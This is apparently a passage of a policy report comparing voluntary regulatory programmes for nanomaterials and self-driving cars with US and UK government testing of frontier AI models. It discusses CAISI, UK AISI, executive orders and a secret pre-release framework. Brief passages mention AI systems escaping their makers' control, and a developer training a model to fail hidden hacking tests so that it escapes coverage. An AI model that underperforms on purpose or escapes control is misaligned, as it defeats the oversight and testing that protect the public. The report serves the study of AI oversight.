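Nanomaterials are made of very small particles and can behave differently from the same chemical in ordinary form. In January 2008 the EPA knew little about which nanomaterials companies were making or whether they were harmful. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2008) invited manufacturers, importers and users to submit what they already knew. Companies could also join an "in-depth" programme and pay for new tests.

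To recruit participants, EPA contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations before and after the launch, and its staff spoke at over 30 meetings. By the six-month deadline, 16 companies and associations had sent information. By December 2008, 29 had done so, covering 123 materials, and four companies had volunteered for the tests. These figures come from EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009). To estimate what was missing, the agency compared the submissions with a commercial catalogue of nanomaterials and a list of consumer products advertised as containing them. It concluded that companies had not reported about 90% of the materials that were probably on sale.

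The information the EPA did receive was mostly about the materials' properties and uses. Very few companies sent studies of whether the materials were poisonous or what became of them in the environment, which the agency most needed to know. Many submissions included confidential details that the agency couldn't disclose, and EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* shows that a few companies kept even their names secret. The agency still called the programme successful at the halfway point, though it conceded that most companies seemed "not inclined to voluntarily test" their products. *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009), from the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, used the same figures to argue that the voluntary approach had failed. The campaigners had the better case on the central question of what was on the market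 and whether it was safe.

Companies faced no consequences for refusing to join. With hundreds of materials in use and no complete list of who made them, an absent company was hard to notice, and the public had no reason to ask about it. Joining, however, could bring trouble. The EPA learned from some submissions that companies were making carbon nanotubes without having filed the legally required notice for a new chemical, and it followed up with them. An AI developer deciding whether to ask if its model counts as "covered" under Executive Order 14409 may similarly wonder what else officials will do with the answer.

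The EPA also used its legal power over nanomaterials while the voluntary programme ran. When a nanomaterial counted as a new chemical, the manufacturer had to notify the agency before making it commercially. The EPA had received more than 50 such notices since 2005, and had responded to some by requiring respirators, limiting releases or ordering tests. For nanomaterials that the law treated as existing chemicals, the agency relied on companies to volunteer information. It had the power to demand that information, and said in 2009 that it was considering doing so. It didn't complete a reporting rule until January 2017, so companies that had expected a slow response were right. A British scheme that began in 2006 also drew a poor response, with just 11 submissions in about two years.

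### Automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, also began with a voluntary programme. In September 2017 it encouraged companies developing self-driving cars to publish a "voluntary safety self-assessment" covering 12 subjects, such as how the car detects objects and what it does when its systems fail. NHTSA stated explicitly that companies didn't have to write an assessment, get the agency's approval for it, or delay road tests because of it.

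Companies that published self-assessments tended to produce something closer to a brochure than a test report. They chose what to include, and NHTSA had set no standard for an adequate assessment. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but has no regulatory power, recommended that NHTSA make the self-assessments compulsory and evaluate them.

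In June 2021, NHTSA instead made a different kind of information compulsory. Its Standing General Order told more than 100 named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or the more common driver-assistance systems, which need a human to pay attention. The agency needed no new statute, because existing law let it demand information from vehicle makers, investigate defects and order recalls. Unlike the 2017 invitation, the order carried penalties for companies that ignored it. In 2024, the robotaxi company Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million for failing to report fully how one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

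The version of the order that took effect in June 2025 is somewhat less strict. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash instead of one, and they must report a minor collision involving an automated driving system only if it causes more than $1,000 of damage. NHTSA publishes the reports as a public download, although companies can ask it to withhold some details, including their description of what happened. The self-assessments are still voluntary.

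Companies must report crashes, but they don't have to show their safety evidence before putting a self-driving car on the road. NHTSA went from inviting companies to share that evidence to ordering crash reports in less than four years, about a third of the time it took to put FedRAMP into statute. NHTSA could move that quickly because Congress had given it the necessary powers long before anyone built a self-driving car.

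### How frontier AI compares

The table sets the American testing agreements beside the three programmes.

| | Who could stay out or leave | Cost of refusing | What the agency publishes | Legal power behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineered plants** | Any developer | Risk of selling an illegal food; absence from a public list | Inventory of completed consultations | Approval of food additives; action against unsafe food |
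| **Nanomaterials** | Any company | Almost none | Participants and non-confidential submissions | Reporting and testing rules, which the EPA was slow to use |
| **Vehicle self-assessments** | Any developer | Little before 2021; crash reports are now compulsory | Crash data, with some details withheld | Information demands, investigations and recalls |
| **Frontier AI testing** | Any developer, on the public terms | Possible loss of goodwill or federal business | Brief summaries and some evaluations | No statute that requires testing |

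Frontier AI has far fewer firms than the chemical or nanomaterials industries. Officials can identify who builds the leading models without a commercial catalogue, and they will notice at once if one of five signatories stops sending them models. This makes AI a little like nuclear power, where King and Lenox thought self-regulation had worked much better than in chemicals. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the operators of American nuclear plants set up an institute to inspect one another. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

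King and Lenox, drawing on work by the sociologist Joseph Rees, didn't think the small number of operators was enough to explain this. Regulation had also reduced competition, so a plant that spent time on safety didn't lose customers to a rival. The commission was also a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", ready to act against any operator that ignored the institute. AI developers compete intensely, and the US testing centre has no comparable regulator to call on. The small number of firms also rules out the statistics that King and Lenox used, because nobody can learn much from an average of five companies.

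AI models differ from engineered plants most in the pace of releases. A new crop takes years to develop, so its developer loses little by spending some of that time answering the FDA's questions. An AI company that releases a new model every few months may lose a good part of the model's useful life by waiting 30 days, so it will be more tempted to send the model to testers late or skip a test, even if it thinks the testers are competent. Official delay also does more harm when releases are frequent. The EPA took eight years to get from its interim report on nanomaterials to a reporting rule.

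Plant developers seem to comply because buyers can look up whether the FDA has finished its consultation on a new variety of corn. Secrecy weakens this pressure on AI developers, since Executive Order 14409 provides no public list of covered models and the threshold is classified. There are good reasons for the secrecy, because a published account of what a model can do to a power grid would help attackers. The EPA had a milder version of this problem with trade secrets, which it dealt with partly by posting edited versions of confidential submissions where companies supplied them. The testing centre could similarly publish the name and test date of each model it has tested, without describing the results, so that customers could see which developers had not taken part.

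Each of the three agencies had a general law that covered the product, though none had a law written for the new technology. Food has to be safe, makers of new chemicals have to file a notice, and carmakers have to recall cars with dangerous defects. The FDA's system suggests that such a law can support a voluntary programme even if the agency rarely uses it, and the nanomaterials programme suggests that companies will ignore a power if they don't expect the agency to use it soon. No federal law gives the testing centre a comparable power over AI models.

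Crash reporting wouldn't delay any model's release, but it would be harder to apply to AI than to cars. A car crash happens on a public road, usually with witnesses, and leaves a damaged car behind. Someone who uses a model to find a way into a hospital's computers has every reason to hide it, and the developer may never learn that its model was involved.

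## Whether the agreements have survived changes of government and leadership

The AI testing agreements are much younger than the FDA's plant consultations, but they have faced harder conditions. Since 2023 the governing party has changed in both the United States and Britain. These changes are a rough natural test of the agreements' durability, because no statute backed the agreements at the time.

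### The American centre under Biden and Trump

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, promised the Biden White House that they would test their models before release and let outsiders test them too. On October 30 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a directive to ensure the safety and security of AI systems (AGORA, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*). Most of the order directed federal agencies, but it also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. The US AI Safety Institute opened within NIST soon afterwards. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, oversaw the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and left in 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025).

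Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) later counted it among the "overreaching and harmful AI policies" that Trump had eliminated. The duty to report test results ended with the order, but the voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in place because they were separate documents. A president had imposed the reporting duty and the next president could cancel it with a signature, so its end doesn't prove that voluntary agreements last longer than laws.

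Kelly left the institute in early February, about a month after NIST's director left. Fortune (2025) reported that neither the institute nor NIST had a permanent head while the new administration was threatening layoffs at both.

In June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute CAISI and changed its mission. Some supporters of AI safeguards were relieved. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted a statement that welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The testing did continue, but the aims changed more than the statement suggested. The centre's current mission, as given on NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, directs testers to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as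 cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is unclear whether that includes the risk of a model escaping its developer's control, which is harder to demonstrate in advance.

According to the same page, the centre must also guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. It therefore has to look for dangerous flaws in these companies' products while defending their interests abroad. An official could do both honestly, but a finding that an American model is unsafe would help a foreign government that wanted to regulate that model.

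### What lasted, and why

Testing continued. Axios noted in May 2026 that CAISI had kept evaluating models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although people had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI development. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July, citing two people familiar with CAISI's work, that tests of frontier models were proceeding as they had under Biden. Some of the experts had also stayed, including Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who joined in 2024 and was still head of AI safety.

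OpenAI and Anthropic also kept their agreements, though on renegotiated terms. Because no statute fixed the purpose of the tests, the Commerce Department needed only the companies' consent to change it. The companies probably agreed readily, since the new purposes were narrower and they were already helping with tests for hacking and weapons.

In the bargaining model, a firm leaves an agreement when a mandate becomes unlikely enough. A federal mandate looked very unlikely in 2025, under a president who had just cancelled one, yet neither company is known to have left. Testing may have been only a small burden, or they may have valued the advice, which both praised publicly that year. But they still had some reason to fear state regulation, and OpenAI had asked for relief from it. Their behaviour in 2025 is therefore good evidence that they would stay under a friendly president, but it does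 not show that they would stay without any threat of regulation.

In spring 2026 the administration gained its own reason to want the tests. Anthropic had developed Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company limited who could use it. Fortune (2026) described the White House as taking up oversight it had once rejected. CAISI signed its three new agreements in May. Nobody can say whether the older agreements would have lasted as long if models had remained less dangerous.

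### Two directors in four months

The centre's leadership was much less stable than its testing. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director. Burns was gone after four days. Citing sources close to the decision, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. Transformer reported that the White House removed Burns, partly because it disliked Anthropic.

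If Transformer is right, officials let a quarrel with one company determine who would test all of them. There was also a reasonable argument against appointing Burns, who would have had to judge a recent employer and its competitors. But the department already knew Burns's work history when it made the offer.

The replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and then spent three years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote in a letter to Lutnick that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall. The evidence that Fall was ousted is weaker than the evidence for Burns, because the Commerce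 Department confirmed that Fall had resigned and gave a plausible reason.

NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had taken office only on June 30, also became acting head of the centre. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks. It still had not done so in early November, according to ABC News.

Testing continued throughout, which suggests that the agreements depend more on the technical staff than on the director. Khanna's letter mentions a joint test by CAISI and UK AISI in July of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. That test required capable staff but no agreement, because the developer lets anyone download the model. The lack of a director probably matters most when testers find something alarming and someone senior has to persuade a company or the White House to act.

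### The signing that Trump cancelled

Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on the afternoon of May 21, 2026. The White House had invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft only the day before. Frazier and Rozenshtein recount that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

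A call that morning from David Sacks, the former AI adviser, derailed the signing. Elon Musk, who ran xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump told reporters that the order might "get in the way" of America's lead over China. Sacks reportedly worried that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, and Tillipman later predicted that federal purchasing would lead to roughly that result.

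Semafor reported that OpenAI supported the order, while Musk and the other opponents had found allies in the vice president's office and among the president's economic advisers. Musk's company, xAI, had signed a testing agreement with CAISI 16 days earlier. It may have been willing to accept a private agreement it had negotiated itself, but not a government-wide process run partly by the NSA. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among the officials who wanted the order signed. Some of Trump's best-known supporters wanted to go further. Days before the ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had asked the president to make testing of advanced models mandatory.

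Accounts differ on whether the 90-day review in the abandoned draft was compulsory. The Next Web said it was, but Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing from a leaked copy, quote nearly the same disclaimer of licensing as in the order Trump eventually signed. They are the better authority because they quote the text. The calls therefore blocked a voluntary framework, which makes the episode more discouraging for anyone hoping for a binding one from this president.

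*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2. The longest period of government access fell from 90 days in the draft to 30 in the signed order, but in practice the government may have lost less than 60 days. Axios described the draft's 90 days as running up to a model's release, while the signed order counts its 30 days back from the release to trusted partners. If those partners get a model six weeks before the public does, the government could have it for about ten weeks before the public release.

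None of this affected CAISI's existing agreements, which continued during the 12 days without an order. But a few phone calls had been enough to stop one order and shorten the access in the next. Companies also lobby against bills in Congress, but there they would have to persuade many more people, which would take longer.

### Closer to the White House

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI became CAISSI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies were still using the old term in December. The new name changed little about the centre's work. The opening items of its mission match almost word for word the June 2025 list that SSTI reproduced, with "SI" in place of "AI".

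Control over the staff changed more. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information of a plan to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre, so White House involvement began around the time of Burns's dismissal and before the May agreements. In November two former officials told the Associated Press, in the article ABC News carried, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

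Critics fear that political appointees will soften or suppress findings to please the industry. They can point to Burns's removal and to the administration's order in June to stop publishing reports. The White House's stated aims for AI also give some grounds for concern. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. International Business Times' *Trump Expands On Plans For New Superintelligence Force* (2026) judged its purpose to be American dominance more than regulation. An office with that goal may not welcome a finding that a leading American model should be held back.

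Others think the testers would gain standing, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department prompted the move. There is good evidence that distance had been a problem. In June, officials restricted two Anthropic models. CAISI had tested the technology days earlier, and Fall had briefed colleagues on it or been briefed himself, but according to Transformer the centre had little influence on the decision.

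Both views could be right, because the same move can make officials more likely to listen to the testers and make it harder for the testers to report bad news. The British institute also has close links to the centre of government, as its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. The critics' case would weaken if CAISSI reported something inconvenient for the White House and was allowed to make it public. If the promised attention brought more money, the case for closer control would look stronger.

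By November it had brought none that was publicly known. The centre gets $10 million a year from Congress. Transformer also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings the total for 2026 to about $15 million. UK AISI has almost six times as much, between $80 million and $90 million. A House bill would raise CAISI's budget to $20 million, the most that the chamber's spending rules allow, and a more ambitious draft would authorise $100 million.

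UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, and the difference shows in what companies publish. Transformer reports that the documents released with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. The comparison may be unfair to CAISI, because some of its findings could be classified and the companies chose what to list. Still, an agreement can last for years without enough funding for thorough tests.

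### Britain under three prime ministers

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the British institute in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025 Keir Starmer's government renamed the institute and said it would concentrate on security, not on bias or freedom of speech. The Americans narrowed their own centre's aims in a similar way four months later. All three of Britain's published memoranda with developers date from Starmer's premiership. By September 2026 Andy Burnham, also of Labour, had become prime minister, and the institute was still testing models.

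The institute changed directors too. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025, and Henry de Zoete was director a year later. But there is no record of a director being removed within days, as happened in the United States. The institute's budget and close links with other agencies probably helped keep it stable. British prime ministers also had less reason to treat it as a rival's project. Sunak had made AI safety a British speciality by hosting the first international summit on it in 2023, and Labour could take over that reputation without giving up much politically.

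Britain's greatest difficulty came from the US government. Politico reported on September 24, 2026, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI. According to Stan, the request originated in the office of Cairncross, one of the two White House officials helping to manage the American testers.

The White House said it wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) linked the request to growing concern about what such models could do to computer systems. The White House's explanation is a reasonable argument for a short delay, since a dangerous model could leak from each additional organization that holds it. It is a weaker argument for withholding the models from the British testing body, whose job is to find flaws and which had recently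 found more of them than its American counterpart, at least according to the companies' published documents.

A senior official also told Politico that an American review came first "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. UK AISI had contributed findings to the documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, so if the policy already existed, it had left the British enough time to test those models before their release. In September, officials may have started enforcing the policy, or they may have wanted a longer review. Someone in the industry had raised this possible conflict in May, asking whether the draft order's 90-day review would stop companies from sharing a model with allies who wanted to run their own tests.

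Anthropic appears to have complied. It had already limited Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations, and said it was working with the US government to extend access to others. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to UK AISI. Britain's memorandum with Anthropic could not have protected the company from the US government's displeasure.

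The White House dropped the request in less than three weeks. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give UK AISI early access without, as The Straits Times put it, running afoul of the administration. Reuters got no immediate comment from Trump's representatives or the two companies. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the change a big win for Britain, but the reversal left Britain dependent on American permission. The administration interrupted the tests without a new law and could do so again.

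### What two countries can and cannot prove

The two histories show fairly clearly that a voluntary testing agreement can survive a change of ruling party, even when the new president campaigned against the previous one's AI policy. Two cases are too few to show how likely this is, and the period is short. The American agreements are just over two years old, younger than the FDA's consultation programme was when it first went through a change of president.

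The comparison also doesn't show whether a statute would have worked better, because neither country had one. Britain's institute has been steadier, but it also had more money, more staff and supportive governments, any of which could explain the difference. Separating these explanations would require a country with a generously funded institute and a hostile government, or one with a law requiring testing and a tiny budget.

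Britain and the United States are not really independent cases either, so counting them as two successes overstates the evidence. Their testers work together and examine models from the same few companies, and a decision in Washington led to the September request, which interrupted British access. If OpenAI and Anthropic lost interest in testing, both countries would probably be affected at once.

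The increase in the models' abilities also makes it harder to judge how durable the agreements are. Officials who might have let the American agreements lapse in 2025 were eager for more of them after Mythos. A long period without frightening new models would test the agreements differently, because officials would have less reason to fund them and companies would have less reason to fear a law. A bad result that threatened a company's most profitable release would also be a different test. No developer is publicly known to have left an agreement over a test result, but it is also not publicly known whether any result has given a developer a strong reason to leave.

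## What outsiders can check: company compliance and government disclosure

Nobody outside a testing agreement can tell whether a bad result has ever strained it, because neither the companies nor the testers have to publish results. Outsiders have had more success checking a broader set of promises that AI companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. Those promises were public, so researchers could compare them with what the companies later disclosed.

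### Scoring the 2023 promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed: seven in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its model's limitations. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company and agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The team used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, so a company that kept a promise without publishing proof got no credit for it. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish proof.

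The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied these files could run the model. Eleven companies scored zero in this area. The paper gives the average for it as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be closer, because the other five companies each got at most two of the three available points, which limits the average to about 21%. The companies also did poorly on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, scoring 34%.

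Some of the high scores mean little. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because companies that produce neither got full marks for a promise that didn't apply to them. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the companies gave the government any non-public information through it. Companies also got credit for a helpful step even when they did something else that worked against the promise.

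Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, based on their 2024 memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute. The researchers could see that the agreements existed, but not which models the companies had handed over or how early. Either company would have received the same score if it had stopped sending models after signing. Google and Microsoft, which signed in May 2026, would presumably earn the point today on equally limited evidence.

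The wording of the promises also makes them hard to enforce, even through public criticism. In July 2023 they applied to models more powerful than any then on the market, but by September they applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Under the July wording, a company catching up with a rival could release its most powerful model to date without testing it and still keep its promise.

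It is even harder to tell whether the promises changed anything. The July signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. The studies of pollution programmes had the same selection problem, and here there are no scores from before the promises. In 2024, *MIT Technology Review* made a rougher check by asking the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, that check also found more progress on technical measures, such as companies attacking their own models to find weaknesses, than on sharing information or reporting to the public. The two checks support each other somewhat, although both depend on what companies chose to say.

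### The pact of September 2026

Nobody arranged to monitor the 2023 promises, an omission that Wang and colleagues call a "key design flaw". The White House accord of September 29, 2026, which followed reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, may have the same flaw. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". ABC News reported that by early November the administration still hadn't said how it would monitor them.

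Outsiders could check some of what the accord asks for, such as whether a company has an outside auditor and a board committee that reads the auditor's reports. This is easier to judge than whether a company has kept the 2023 promise to "empower" safety teams. What the auditor finds and whether the board acts on it matter most, but the administration hasn't said whether it will see the reports, let alone publish them. A company could therefore keep every promise that outsiders can check while its board ignored an audit that found serious problems.

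### Whether a model reached the testers

Outsiders cannot easily settle a dispute over whether a company gave testers a model before release, because neither NIST nor the developers publish a log of what testers received and when. On July 21, 2026, Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The statement may well be accurate, but no public government record shows how many days the testers had or whether they could turn the safeguards off, and outsiders would need both facts to judge whether the access was useful.

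The public terms are also too vague to settle whether a company has complied. The 2024 agreements promised access to "major new models", so a company accused of skipping a test could reply that the model wasn't major. Anthropic's decision not to give Claude Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI is a clearer case only because nobody disputed the facts. Even then, the British government didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking its memorandum, and a breach would have been hard to show.

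It is unclear to outsiders whether the framework under Executive Order 14409 covers open-source models. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes it as covering models whose developers don't release their code. But *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that officials also discussed open-source models when they briefed companies in August. If a developer released a downloadable model without asking for an assessment, outsiders couldn't tell whether the developer had ignored the framework or the framework didn't cover the model.

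### The halt to public reports

Until June 2026, the public could learn a little from CAISI's reports. That month the administration told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of leading models, according to unnamed sources cited in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) and by other journalists. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, described the halt as a pause while officials implemented the new executive order.

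A short pause would have been reasonable while officials designed a classified test of hacking ability, because a public report might have revealed what the test would measure. But officials finished the framework by the start of August, and the centre still wasn't publishing reports in November. Some of the order's other tasks may have taken longer, but that wouldn't explain a halt to reports on subjects such as biological weapons, which the order's testing provisions don't cover.

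Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. By then OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. When the Associated Press asked about the centre in November, the White House didn't answer the specific questions. It pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from a council of science advisers.

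ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash new cars into walls and share the data with the public. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI testers, because a detailed account of a model's hacking skills might help an attacker, a risk that crash data doesn't carry. Still, a hospital that wants to buy an AI model can't look up even a general government rating and has to rely on documents from the company selling it.

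### The unpublished framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before officials finished it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 the White House went over it with a larger group. Forlini reports that Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller companies attended. Companies that weren't invited didn't learn what it contained, and three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

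CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. A month later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed some things outsiders still didn't know: which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. That last point had just caused a dispute with Britain. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, although the order disclaims licensing. To judge which description is fairer, outsiders would need to see both the framework's text and how officials use it.

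Protect Democracy, an American non-profit that opposes the concentration of power in the presidency, requested the text on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request federal records, and sued on September 1. It argues, as Allen puts it, that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products and which customers get access, with no oversight from Congress or the public. The claim about releases goes further than the public evidence, since the order leaves that decision to the developer, but the claim about customers has more support.

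The government first sent 132 pages. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, read them and concluded that officials had revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to a few kinds of document, including the framework itself and documents that name the trusted partners or give the scheme's legal authority. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite a September agreement with the group.

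The refusal was still informative because the government supplied an index describing each record, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reviews. The framework is seven pages long and dated July 31. Another 28 records, nearly all emails to AI developers, identify trusted partners that officials had cleared to receive a covered model early. The earliest is dated June 25, so officials were already clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework.

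According to the index, the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that the government received for national security purposes. Developers probably supplied those lists, which would give a power company a better chance of early access if it already buys from a leading developer. This could be a sensible way to reach important users quickly, but it could also leave out a small utility that needs the help more. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials considered that.

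The government pointed to only one record on the framework's legal authority, a draft executive order from May 24, three days after Trump cancelled the first signing. The draft includes a discussion of legal authority between the National Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. A purely voluntary scheme may not need much legal authority, but clearing some customers and not others is closer to a decision that affects people's interests, and one would expect officials to have a legal reason ready.

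To justify withholding the framework, the government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, and the confidentiality of presidential and internal discussions. For the emails about partners, it also cited commercial secrecy. It warned in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds, and the framework had not been published by early December.

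### One agency sets the standard and applies it

Secrecy makes it more important that someone inside the government can catch mistakes. That strengthens the Federation of American Scientists' objection that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models have crossed it.

An error in the test could go unnoticed. Suppose the test has 50 hacking tasks, and a model counts as covered if it completes 30. A model that can do 70% of such tasks should complete 35 and count as covered. But if ten of the tasks are faulty and no model can complete them, this model will complete only 28 of the remaining 40, and the NSA will decide that it isn't covered. The developer has no reason to complain, since the mistake spares it a review, and nobody else knows that the test took place.

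The opposite mistake, in which the NSA wrongly labels a harmless model as dangerous, is easier to catch because the developer has every reason to object. Over time, these complaints would tend to correct tests that are too strict but not those that are too lenient. An independent assessor would be most useful for finding the lenient ones.

One answer to the federation's objection is that American agencies often write a standard and then apply it, and few people think the FDA should let someone else decide which foods are unsafe. The NSA also knows more about breaking into computers than most possible assessors, and has no commercial stake in any developer's success. But agencies that combine the two roles usually publish the standard, explain their decisions and defend them in court if someone sues. The order doesn't require the NSA to do any of this publicly. The federation acknowledges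 that using an outside assessor would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because suitable research centres already have secure buildings and government contracts.

### What could happen to a bad result

Suppose a developer gives CAISI a new model five weeks before launch. Within ten days, the testers find that the model will help someone shut down the pumps at a water utility, even with its safeguards on.

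The developer didn't have to send the model, and the order doesn't change that, as Mondaq points out. After finding the problem, the testers would presumably tell the centre's acting director, and perhaps the White House office to which its staff now informally report. No public term sets a deadline for telling anyone else. If the NSA is also assessing the model, its officials choose how much to tell the developer. They might decide that the details are too secret to share and send only a general warning, which the company's engineers would find difficult to act on.

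The developer then decides whether to repair the safeguards, postpone the launch or go ahead as planned. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* reads the order as ruling out "an FDA for AI", so officials can't use the framework to refuse permission. Under the published terms, the company doesn't have to tell the testers what it chose or why. If it says it has fixed the problem, nobody has to retest the model to check.

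Trusted partners, possibly including the water utility, may receive the model next. They would have the most use for the finding, but no published rule entitles them to be told about it.

The public would probably be the last to hear about the problem, if it heard at all. The centre has stopped publishing its reports. The developer can describe the problem in the documents it releases with the model, leave it out, or mention only that government experts tested the model. Members of Congress can ask questions, but officials can put off answering unless a committee issues a subpoena. Anyone who requested the test report under the Freedom of Information Act would probably face the same exemptions that Protect Democracy did.

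Somebody would probably step in well before this, since an official who learned of a threat to water supplies would surely call the company. But no public term requires anyone to record or explain that call. If the launch slipped by a month, outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had prevented a disaster or helped a competitor. Nor could they tell from an on-time launch whether the model had passed its tests or the company had ignored the result.

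### Secret questions and secret standards

Much of this information should stay secret. If a developer knew the exact hacking tasks, it could train its model to fail them to avoid being covered. Published tests and results could help attackers and show a foreign intelligence service what the NSA can and can't do. Companies would also be slower to hand over unprotected models and customer lists if they expected the details to reach the press.

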